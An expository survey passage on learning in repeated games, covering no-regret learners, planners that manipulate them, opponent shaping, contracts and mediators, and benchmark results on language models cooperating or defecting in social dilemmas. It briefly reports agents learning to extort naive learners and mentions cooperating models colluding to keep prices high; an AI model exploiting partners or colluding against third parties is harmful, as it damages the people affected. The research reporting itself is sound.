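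In any round of the donation game, Ann earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Defecting is therefore her best single action in hindsight, and her regret equals the number of times she cooperated. If her regret per round shrinks to zero, so does her rate of cooperation.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes exponential weights, a standard no-regret rule. It gives each action a weight that grows with the total payoff the action would have earned so far, and chooses actions in proportion to their weights. With two actions, n rounds and payoffs that span a range of h, a well-tuned version has average regret of at most 2h√(ln 2/n) per round. The range in the donation game is 4, so over 10,000 rounds this learner cooperates less than 7% of the time on average.

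Ordinary regret is misleading when opponents react. If Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat for 100 rounds, each earns 200. But Ann's regret is 100, because she would have earned 300 by always defecting if Ben had still cooperated every time. In fact he would have stopped after the first round, and she would have earned 3. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses tit-for-tat to show that a good strategy for repeated play can have high regret, while two players who minimise regret end up defecting.

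Policy regret corrects this by comparing Ann's earnings with what another action would have earned once her opponents had reacted to it. By this measure, always cooperating is the best fixed action against tit-for-tat. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that in some settings, anyone who does well by one of the two measures must do badly by the other. Liu and colleagues also compare earnings with those of strategies that respond to past moves, and by that measure two tit-for-tat players have almost no regret.

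No learner can keep such regret low against every possible partner, because a single move may change a partner's behaviour permanently. Suppose Ben sees Ann's first move, then picks one action and repeats it for the rest of the match. He may cooperate if she cooperated first and defect otherwise, or he may do the reverse. However Ann randomises her first move, against one of these two Bens she will average at least 1 a round less than the best fixed action would have earned. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games* (2022) examines limits of this sort. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that players respond similarly to similar histories.

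If Ann learns over strategies, she can take Ben's reactions into account. Suppose he is 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after she cooperates than after she defects. If she cooperates 10 percentage points more often, she gives up 0.1 a round, but he cooperates 5 percentage points more often, which brings her 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. She therefore learns to cooperate, and would do so whenever the difference in his response was more than 33⅓ percentage points.

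Two selfish learners seldom reach cooperation by themselves. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of learners that tried small random changes to their strategies and kept those that raised their own payoff. Each strategy set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In a donation game where cooperating gave the partner a benefit of 2, only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation. Pairs that began by always defecting continued to do so, because neither learner gained by being the first to cooperate a little more.

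Replacing one of the two learners was enough to change this. When the two were earning similar amounts, the replacement kept changes to its strategy that raised their total payoff. Otherwise, it kept changes that narrowed the gap. Starting from mutual defection, it began to cooperate occasionally, and eventually found a conditional strategy that made cooperation the selfish learner's best reply. Most pairs then cooperated fully. Both criteria were necessary, since a learner that used only the total was exploited, and one that used only equality often ended up with equally low payoffs.

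McAvoy and colleagues then let the two learning rules compete under the replicator dynamics. Selfish learning won when players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies, because players who use the other rule lose at first by cooperating. With more than about 60 chances, the other rule took over.

### A planner against a no-regret learner

Learners over actions won't cooperate in the donation game, but an opponent can steer them in other games. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a planner can earn by choosing its moves for a whole match against a no-regret learner.

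The planner can get almost the leader's payoff per round if none of the learner's actions is dominated. It plays the leader's plan every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's only best reply. Every other reply adds to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can make such replies in only a vanishing share of rounds. In the hawk-dove game, the planner claims every time, the learner learns to yield, and the planner averages almost 4. The planner needs to know only the payoffs and that its opponent is a no-regret learner.

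A planner can gain even more against some learners. Deng and colleagues showed this with the following game, in which each cell lists the planner's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner plays Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Planner plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the planner plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, which gives the planner −2. If the planner plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0 whatever the learner does. The leader's payoff is therefore 0.

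Now suppose the learner plays whichever action would have earned the most so far, starting with Left, and the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, Left would have earned 5, Middle −500 and Right 0. About five rounds of Bottom erase Left's lead, and the learner switches to Right. Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but it starts 500 points behind Right and catches up only as the match ends. The planner earns 2 in each of the last 495 rounds or so, and averages about 0.99 per round over the whole match.

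The learner in this example has no regret, because it earns 0 in total and no single action would have earned more. Deng and colleagues proved that the planner's trick works against any *mean-based* learner, one that rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. Exponential weights and several other popular rules are mean-based.

The planner can't average more than the leader's payoff if the game is constant-sum (one side's gain is always the other's loss) or if the learner has only two actions. No planner can get more than that in the long run, either, if the learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero. Swap regret is what a player could have gained by choosing a substitute for each action and playing the substitute every time. The learner above has high swap regret, because it would have earned about 495 more by playing Middle in every round where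 it played Right.

Learners with two actions are safe because low regret already gives them low swap regret. They can replace the first action with the second, the second with the first, or do both at once, and the gain from doing both is the sum of the gains from each replacement alone.

### Learning rules that resist manipulation

As Hartline explains, a learner with no swap regret keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it played each action. After switching to Right in the game above, it would soon find that Middle would have done better in those rounds, and it would switch again. The planner would then get −2 a round.

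This protection can be slow to take effect. In one of Hartline's examples, a planner earns 1 if it plays Up while the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the learner gains 0.01 by answering Up with Right instead of Left. Once the learner notices this, it will play Right and the planner will get 0. But while the learner's regret is still 0.005 a round, the planner can play Up half the time and average 0.5.

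Being hard to manipulate can also make a learner easier to lead when the planner doesn't know the learner's payoffs and has to find the leader's plan by watching how the learner responds. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which finding the plan takes exponentially many rounds against a particular mean-based learner, because the planner has to outweigh a growing history before it can see each new response. In the same games, the planner can find the plan efficiently against a learner with no swap regret.

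*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) notes that in some games, both the learner and the planner do better if the learner uses a rule that the planner can manipulate. So no single rule is best against every planner in every game.

In games with several stages or private information, such as card games, a learner with low swap regret may still be open to manipulation. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) defines a stricter measure, profile swap regret, for a broad class of games. Learners that keep it low can't be manipulated, and any learner that doesn't would have done better against some planner by keeping it low.

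A group of learners may need to coordinate to protect itself. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) give the example of sellers who use pricing algorithms on a marketplace whose owner can design the rules to profit from them. Even if each seller has no swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its own behaviour over time, because the sellers randomize independently.

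Collina and colleagues found learning rules that remove this advantage if all the sellers use them. The owner can then do no better than repeat one fixed plan, and the sellers don't need to know what the owner is trying to maximise for this to work. But the sellers' algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium between the sellers in every round. The researchers proved that, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, no set of fast algorithms can give the same guarantees in every game.

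### Learning with an eye on the opponent's learning

A planner in these results knows the game and chooses its plan in advance. In opponent shaping, agents instead learn how to influence other learners. This approach began with *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a method called LOLA for agents that learn strategies.

A naive learner changes its strategy in whatever direction would raise its payoff if its opponent's strategy stayed the same. A LOLA learner assumes that the opponent is about to take one such step. If a and b are Ann's and Ben's strategies and V_A and V_B their payoffs, she tries to raise

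V_A(a, b + Δb), where Δb = η × ∂V_B/∂b.

Here η is the size of Ben's learning steps. Because Δb depends on Ann's strategy, she can change what he learns by changing how she plays.

Suppose Ann always defects and Ben cooperates 10% of the time. She considers returning his cooperation 10% of the time.

- This would lower her payoff by 0.01 a round, because he gives her few chances to return anything. A naive Ann would reject it.
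- It would also raise the payoff Ben gets from each extra cooperation by 0.3. If η is 0.1, he will cooperate 3 percentage points more after his next step than he otherwise would, which is worth 0.09 to Ann. A LOLA learner therefore makes the change.

An agent steering a learning opponent would not start cooperating after the opponent defects, because that would lower the agent's payoff and give the opponent less reason to cooperate. The agent's strategy moves towards tit-for-tat.

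In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners usually ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. LOLA learners also earned more than naive learners when the two met, and had the highest average payoff in a tournament of learning methods. An agent that looked one step further ahead to try to exploit LOLA gained nothing extra.

LOLA requires the opponent's strategy, or an estimate of it, and assumes a particular learning rule. When two LOLA learners meet, each wrongly models the other as naive. Later methods avoid both problems by treating the opponent's learning as part of the environment. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), an agent plays a long series of matches against a naive learner that updates its strategy between matches. The agent remembers earlier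 matches and is trained to maximise its total payoff over the series, so it can learn by ordinary trial and error how its moves affect what the opponent learns.

Naive learners are hard to steer partly because they usually update from many games at once, so a single move has little effect on what they learn. Meulemans and colleagues' method gives each move credit for its later effect on all of those games. An earlier method, M-FOS, put too much weight on the current game. In their experiments, the whole group of neural networks trained with M-FOS fell into defection, but networks trained with the new method cooperated with each other.

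Opponents can sometimes benefit from being shaped. In one game, two players collect apples and can temporarily freeze each other. The apples grow faster if somebody spends time cleaning a nearby river. The shaping agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to freeze them less often, but those partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods.

### From extortion to cooperation

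Meulemans and colleagues used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain how self-interested shaping can end in cooperation. Their account has three steps.

1. **Agents learn to extort naive learners.** A shaping agent that starts by always defecting discovers that it can teach a naive learner to cooperate while returning only part of that cooperation.
2. **Extortioners who meet each other become cooperative.** Each tries to make the other cooperate more, and both learn to be more generous.
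3. **A mixed group combines the two pressures.** Naive learners give shaping agents a reason to stop always defecting, and other shaping agents give them a reason to stop extorting.

The second step is surprising because two extortioners earn nothing from each other in a very long match. A calculation with the donation game shows why they become more generous. Suppose Ann and Ben both cooperate in the first round. After that, each cooperates 60% of the time if the other has just cooperated, and never if the other has just defected. Cooperation soon dies out, and each earns 5 over the whole match. If Ann instead returns Ben's cooperation 80% of the time, cooperation lasts longer, and she earns about 5.8 while Ben earns about 7.3. Ben gains more than Ann does from her generosity, but she also gains, as she would whenever Ben returned more than a third of her cooperation.

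The third step depends on the naive learners. When Meulemans and colleagues trained shaping agents only with one another, the agents remained in mutual defection. None of them faced an opponent that learned over a series of matches, so their training provided no evidence that conditional cooperation could change an opponent's behaviour.

This account also explains why LOLA works. A LOLA learner models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current strategy, which gives it a reason to shape the opponent's learning. If the LOLA learner looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled opponent stays close to the real one, and two LOLA learners cooperate. In experiments where they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both did badly.

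### Fixed players in the training pool

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that training doesn't require a separate group of naive learners. They trained neural networks on games of 100 rounds. Each network played half its games against other networks in training and half against fixed players. Each fixed player's chances of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result were drawn at random. The networks received no label identifying which kind of opponent they faced.

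The networks learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if the researchers removed the fixed players, or kept them but identified each opponent at the start of the game.

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in stages. First they trained a network only against fixed players, and it learned to work out an opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this network and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen network adapted to its opponent, the new one learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two of these extorting networks together, and both became more cooperative, within each game and over the course of training.

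A network in the mixed pool is therefore both a naive learner and a shaper. Within a game, it adapts to its opponent, which makes it vulnerable to extortion. Over many games, it learns to exploit the same weakness in others. Identifying opponents probably destroys cooperation because a network that knows which opponent it faces no longer has to learn from that opponent's behaviour, so the opponent cannot shape it and the pressure that leads to cooperation disappears. For Gauthier's constrained maximisers, by contrast, recognising the other player's type made cooperation possible.

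These studies suggest that developers who want learning agents to cooperate should keep simple opponents in training, without telling the agents which opponents are simple, even if the agents will later meet mostly sophisticated ones. The simple opponents don't have to be cooperative or able to learn. Weis and colleagues' random players helped only by making it worthwhile to find out how an opponent behaves. Agents trained this way may cooperate with each other but still exploit simpler opponents, as Meulemans and colleagues' agents did, so testing them only against one another would make them look more cooperative than they are.

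The evidence comes mostly from small networks playing the prisoner's dilemma, and the last stage was not always stable. In experiments by Weis and colleagues, the two extortioners settled into cooperation when trained with a method that predicts how a game will continue. With a standard method that learns directly from rewards, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into defection.

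### How responsive a learner should be

If others can exploit a learner because it adapts, it may do better by adapting less. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, studied how strongly learners should respond to differences in payoff. Their learners adjust single actions. From time to time, a player compares its current payoff with what the other action would earn, and switches with probability

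1/(1 + e^(−βg)),

where g is the gain from switching and β is the player's responsiveness. At β = 0, the player switches half the time regardless of payoffs. When switching would gain 1, a player with β = 1 switches 73% of the time and one with β = 3 switches 95% of the time.

In the donation game, a more responsive player always does better. Players with responsiveness β = 1 cooperate 27% of the time and earn 0.54 from each other. A newcomer with β = 3 cooperates 5% of the time and earns 0.76 from them, so responsiveness spreads. When everyone has β = 3, each player earns about 0.09. Couto and colleagues found that responsiveness keeps rising in most prisoner's dilemmas while average payoffs fall. The exceptions are games in which a player gains little by defecting on a cooperator compared with what it loses by cooperating with a defector. In those games, a player who sometimes cooperates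 can make its partner more likely to cooperate too.

Being responsive can put a player at a disadvantage in the hawk-dove game, which Couto and colleagues study as the snowdrift game. With the payoffs used here, the player named on the left earns these averages in their model.

| | Against β = 1 | Against β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **β = 1** | 1.56 | 2.32 |
| **β = 3** | 1.27 | 1.93 |

A player does better by being less responsive, whichever type of opponent it faces. When both players are claiming, each would gain 1 by yielding, and the more responsive player is more likely to do so. If the less responsive player is yielding, it sometimes returns to claiming even though this lowers its payoff, and the more responsive player often then yields. Poor learning therefore works as a commitment, much like a rigid hawk's refusal to yield. But players earn only 1.56 each when everyone is less responsive,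 compared with 1.93 when everyone has β = 3.

Responsiveness doesn't fall to zero, because players who ignore payoffs altogether make too many mistakes. In one snowdrift game that Couto and colleagues simulated, responsiveness rose from zero and settled at about 5.6, with payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation yields 1 more than mutual defection.

In some stag hunts, responsiveness first rises to a moderate level across the population, which then splits into one group that keeps becoming more responsive and another that drifts towards acting at random. The split happens only when hunting hare is the safer choice, as it is with the payoffs used here. Two highly responsive players then usually settle on hare. A player who acts almost at random sometimes hunts stag, and a responsive partner follows, so both get the higher payoff for a while. Average payoffs eventually rise after the split.

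Learning badly can still be an advantage in a larger group, even though each player has less influence on the others. When Couto and colleagues studied groups of three contributing to a shared project, they again found that responsiveness could rise without limit, settle or split, depending on how the benefits grew with the number of contributors.

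## Contracts, mediators and costly commitments

A partner who recognises, predicts or steers others can sometimes bring about cooperation in a game where defecting gives the higher payoff. An outside arrangement can do the same by changing the payoffs. Suppose Ann and Ben have a binding agreement that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay the other 2. If Ann cooperates, Ben gets 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. He will cooperate even if he is a myopic best-responder who knows nothing about her except that she will cooperate. But somebody has to arrange the agreement, and somebody has to make Ben pay if he defects.

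### Paying to arrange a deal

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, studied a population in which some players propose such deals before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A proposer pays e to arrange a deal, cooperates if the partner accepts, and otherwise refuses to play. A partner who accepts and then defects must pay the proposer compensation d. When two proposers meet, only one has to arrange the deal, so each pays e/2 on average.

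The population also contains four other types:

- unconditional cooperators, who accept every deal and keep it;
- defectors, who refuse every deal;
- false accepters, who accept deals and then defect;
- free-riders, who accept deals and keep them but never propose one, and who defect when nobody proposes.

With e = 0.4 and d = 2, the payoffs in the donation game to the player named on the left are as follows.

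| | Against proposer | Against cooperator | Against free-rider | Against false accepter | Against defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Cooperator** | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Free-rider** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **False accepter** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two proposers get 2 − e/2 each, while a false accepter gets 3 − d from a proposer. Rare false accepters therefore can't invade a population of proposers if

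2 − e/2 > 3 − d, which means d > 1 + e/2.

The 1 is what a false accepter gains by defecting, and e/2 is what it saves by never arranging a deal. With e = 0.4, the compensation d has to exceed 1.2. For a rare proposer to invade a population of false accepters, d has to exceed 1 + e, or 1.4. Han and colleagues test whether a lone proposer is more likely to take over a population of false accepters than the reverse. This requires d to exceed 1.3, halfway between the other two thresholds.

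If false accepters sometimes escape payment, the average compensation must meet the condition. With e = 0.4 and half of them escaping, d must exceed 2.4 instead of 1.2.

Han and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players with a smaller benefit from cooperation, so that mutual cooperation gave each player 1 instead of 2. When arranging a deal reduced payoffs only slightly and compensation was 4, the population consisted entirely of proposers most of the time. Sometimes unconditional cooperators, who avoid that reduction by not arranging deals, replaced the proposers. Defecting types then exploited the cooperators and took over, until proposers returned.

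Once compensation was high enough to deter false accepters, raising it further made little difference. The cost of arranging a deal mattered more. When that cost exceeded two-thirds of the payoff from mutual cooperation, free-riders began to dominate and defectors also increased.

Han and colleagues also compared these deals with punishment that players impose without prior agreement. When arranging a deal and punishing each reduced a player's payoff by the same small amount, punishers had to inflict a loss of about 14 to produce as much cooperation as the deals did. When both reduced it by a large amount, punishment worked better than the deals because it also deterred the free-riders.

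### Free-riders who keep their word

Free-riders are harder to exclude than false accepters because they never break a deal. Among proposers, a free-rider gets 2 while the proposers get 1.8, so free-riders can always invade. But two free-riders who meet get nothing, since neither proposes.

A best-responder faces the same temptation. If Ben is going to propose, Ann gets 2 by waiting and 1.8 by also proposing. If he isn't but would accept her offer, she gets 1.6 by proposing and 0 by waiting. Compensation has solved the prisoner's dilemma, but deciding who arranges the deal is now a version of the hawk-dove game, in which each player would rather the other did it.

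As in the hawk-dove game, the two types can coexist. Han and colleagues couldn't observe this because they assumed that new types appear so rarely that one type has always replaced the other before the next arrives. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, dropped that assumption and found stable mixtures of proposers and free-riders. In the donation game, the proposers' share settles at

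(2 − e)/(2 − e/2).

With e = 0.4, eight in nine agents are proposers and everyone earns about 1.78, almost as much as the 1.8 they would earn if all were proposers. With e = 1.5, only 40% are proposers and everyone earns 0.8.

Free-riders can even help proposers survive. So far, a proposer has paid only when the partner accepted, but in practice people may have to spend money or time before they get an answer. If a proposer always pays 0.4, a rare proposer among defectors loses 0.4 in every meeting and can't spread. Free-riders also defect when nobody offers a deal, so among defectors they do no worse than the defectors and can become more common by chance. Once they exceed a fifth of the population, proposers earn enough from them to spread. When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues removed the free-riders from simulations with advance payment, defectors took over.

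In repeated games, where one payment can cover many rounds, proposers no longer needed this help, and free-riders generally reduced cooperation. The researchers also let players who defected by mistake apologise with a payment. If this payment was too small, players who accepted deals, defected every time and then apologised took over.

Proposers can stop free-riding by refusing to play with anyone who won't pay half the cost. A free-rider who agrees to pay then earns 1.8 from a proposer, the same as proposers earn from each other, but still gets nothing from another free-rider. By Han and colleagues' test, proposers who don't insist on sharing can succeed in the donation game with arrangement costs of up to 4/3, while those who do can succeed with costs of up to 4. Near that higher limit they earn very little, since each pays almost 2 to get 2. *Words are not Wind* (2023) models a similar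 rule, under which an arrangement takes effect only if both players offer it, and both then pay.

An agent that can predict its partner's behaviour can also do without a deal in some cases. Han, Santos and colleagues (2015) argue in *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* that recognising intentions can help where deals are too costly to arrange or too weakly enforced. If Ann is confident that Ben will cooperate, she can save the cost of arranging a deal with him.

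### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that chooses actions for players who delegate to it. Its plan is public, and any player can choose to act alone instead. In the donation game, a mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of the one who delegates if only one does. The payoffs to the player named on the left are then as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
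|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating never yields less than defecting, and it yields 2 more when the other player also delegates. A best-responder can therefore delegate without knowing anything about its partner. The result resembles program equilibrium, but neither player has to read the other's code.

In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) point out that a player can't pretend to delegate and then defect, because the mediator makes the move. They also cite a proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz that in every symmetric game, some mediator can achieve the highest total payoff in an equilibrium where everyone delegates.

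But the plan has to give players a reason to delegate. If the mediator in the donation game cooperated for anyone who delegated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and a best-responder would refuse. Ivanov and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a mediator alongside learning agents. When they trained the mediator only to maximise total payoffs, some agents didn't delegate, either because its aims conflicted with theirs or because they could exploit the agents who did. Adding constraints that made delegating worthwhile solved this. The mediator also had more power when agents had to delegate for several steps at a time.

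Another kind of mediator lets players state what they would do on their own and changes their actions only if no delegating player ends up worse off. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives the example of a mediator that can move someone from a crowded restaurant to one with free tables. In the donation game, if Ann and Ben both chose to defect and delegated, the mediator would make both cooperate, since each would get 2 instead of 0.

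### Contracts that move payoffs

A contract leaves the players free to choose their actions but transfers payoffs between them afterwards. Suppose Ann and Ben sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays 2 to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 0 |

Cooperating now yields 1 more than defecting whatever the other player does, so even a myopic best-responder cooperates. Any transfer above 1 would be enough. Both players should sign if they can look one step ahead, because each gets 2 with the contract and 0 without it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) also uses contracts that only transfer rewards, on the grounds that contracts requiring particular actions can be harder to specify or enforce.

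Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied games in which every player can see the full state of the game. They proved that if one player may propose any contract and the others can only accept or reject it, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the highest possible total payoff. Voluntary gifts can't achieve this, since a selfish player has no reason to give anything once the other has acted.

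The players may split the total very unequally. If Ben expects nothing without a contract, Ann can charge him almost 2 for signing. She then gets nearly 4 and he gets nearly 0, much like a hawk and a dove. Limiting such charges makes the outcome fairer but can rule out some contracts needed for the highest total. If several players can propose contracts, the theorem no longer holds, because a player may use one contract to improve its bargaining position over the next.

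Contracts can also settle who gives way in a hawk-dove game. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) considers agreements that compensate whoever takes the less attractive role. If Ann pays 0.4 to arrange a deal in which she claims and Ben yields, and then pays Ben 1.8, each ends up with 1.8. In the random equilibrium, each would get 2/3.

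Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learning agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate fully. In a version of the apple-collecting game from the previous section, agents could offer to pay for each piece of waste removed from the river. Standard training worked less well in this game with four or eight agents. Training worked better when agents first practised under random contracts and only then learned which ones to offer. However, the researchers designed the form of the contracts, so the agents only had to settle on a number, such as the payment per piece of waste.

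### Language models with and without a mechanism

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediators and contracts with repetition and reputation, using language models as the players. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and described the games without naming them.

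The models played four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma;
- a Traveler's Dilemma with numbers from 2 to 5;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the returns;
- a public goods game, in which three players can each put 1 point into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally.

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Earlier studies had found this tendency in models that reason at length, but here it also appeared in models without that ability. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point about 80% of the time.

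The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they met new partners each round and could see each partner's recent actions. A fuller version of reputation also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players voted on which one to use. Players could still decline to delegate to the mediator, and a contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

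The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not calculated |
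| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts had the highest average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even when it was in their interest, and with three players there are more chances for someone to stay out. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best action but still picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable".

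For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran the replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps. GPT-4o's results show why selection helped with a mechanism and did harm without one. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o was the most cooperative model, and selection reduced its share because it cooperated with defectors and averaged only 0.72 points, while the others averaged between 1.06 and 1.28. With a mediator, it was the least cooperative model. It averaged 1.31 points because it didn't reliably delegate, while the others averaged at least 1.75, so selection reduced its share there too.

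Selection also changed which models did well. Under contracts, the non-reasoning version of Gemini averaged 1.14 on the rescaled measure, more than it could have earned if everyone had cooperated. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen3-30B began with the second-highest payoff but ended with the second-lowest as the other models' shares changed.

The near-perfect scores after selection apply only to competition among these six models. Nobody had trained any of them to find weaknesses in a mediator or contract, and the replicator dynamics can't introduce a new type that might find them.

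Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of mechanism, game and models only three times, so individual results can be very uncertain. Claude's average under contracts in the public goods game, for example, was 0.85 points, with a reported uncertainty of 0.62. They base their conclusions on averages across many combinations. The large gap between having no mechanism and having a mediator or contract is much more certain than the ranking of contracts above mediation.

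### Why reputation did poorly

In theory, reputation can sustain full cooperation in all four games. A player can cooperate with partners in good standing and defect on the rest, and anyone who defects on a partner in good standing loses that status. If another round is likely enough, a selfish player then does better by cooperating.

The models didn't treat each other this way. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they didn't reward cooperation. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A selfish player therefore had little reason to build a good reputation. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned uncertainty about other players but hardly mentioned reciprocity.

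Defection was also common in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, where all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected between 50% and 100% of the time. Because players kept changing partners, an early defection could affect how several other players treated the defector.

The fuller record should have helped the models distinguish exploitation from punishment. If Ben defected in the last round, Ann can't tell from his actions alone whether he was exploiting a cooperator or punishing a defector. But average payoffs were lower when the models could see this information. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories poorly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models also tended to cooperate more when they saw fewer past rounds, and when another round was less likely. The theory predicts the opposite of the second finding, so the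 models were probably not weighing the future value of a good reputation.

### Who has to enforce the deal

In *CoopEval*, the software running the games enforced every agreement. The mediator always followed its published plan, and contract payments were automatic. Christoffersen and colleagues made the same assumption, so an agent in their model can defect but can't then refuse to pay. These experiments show that agents can choose and use good agreements when enforcement is certain, but they don't test whether agents would keep agreements they could break.

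Outside a simulation, a mediator needs control over the players' actions, and a contract needs someone who can see what each player did and make the transfer. Some payoffs can't be transferred, such as the value of a keepsake to its owner. *CoopEval* also deducted nothing from players' payoffs for arranging agreements, which removed the incentive to leave the arranging to others. That incentive lets free-riders spread in Han and colleagues' model.

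Repeated play needs no outside enforcer, because the players can punish defection themselves. It produced less cooperation than mediation or contracts in the mixed population, but almost as much after selection. An enforcer may therefore be most useful when partners rarely meet again, or when many of them are poor at reciprocating.

Agreements that help the players can still harm other people. The Traveler's Dilemma in *CoopEval* can describe two sellers who cooperate by keeping their prices high. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* argues that commitment can spread even when it hurts the common good, because its spread depends on whether it benefits those who commit.

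## Language-model agents in groups without enforcement

When nothing enforced cooperation, all but one of the models in *CoopEval* defected almost every time. Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer. The first results on how this affects cooperation, from 2025, suggested that it makes models worse partners. Results from 2026 suggest that a model's developer, its instructions and the other members of its group matter at least as much as this training does.

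### Reasoning models that free-ride

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models that answer directly with counterparts that reason first. In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them in a pot, which is doubled and split equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, but if everyone contributes, everyone ends with 200. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can give 100 points to the other, who receives double that amount. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 single-round games.

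| Models (direct / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The two models in a pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps. With 15 steps, its contribution rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. The rate also fell by more than half when they asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and choose again.

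In a single round, keeping the points pays more whatever the others do, so a reasoning model that keeps them has understood the game correctly. Repeating the game gives the model a reason to contribute, but o1 made little use of this. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds, without telling the models in advance that the game would repeat. Groups with only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups with only o1 earned 740.

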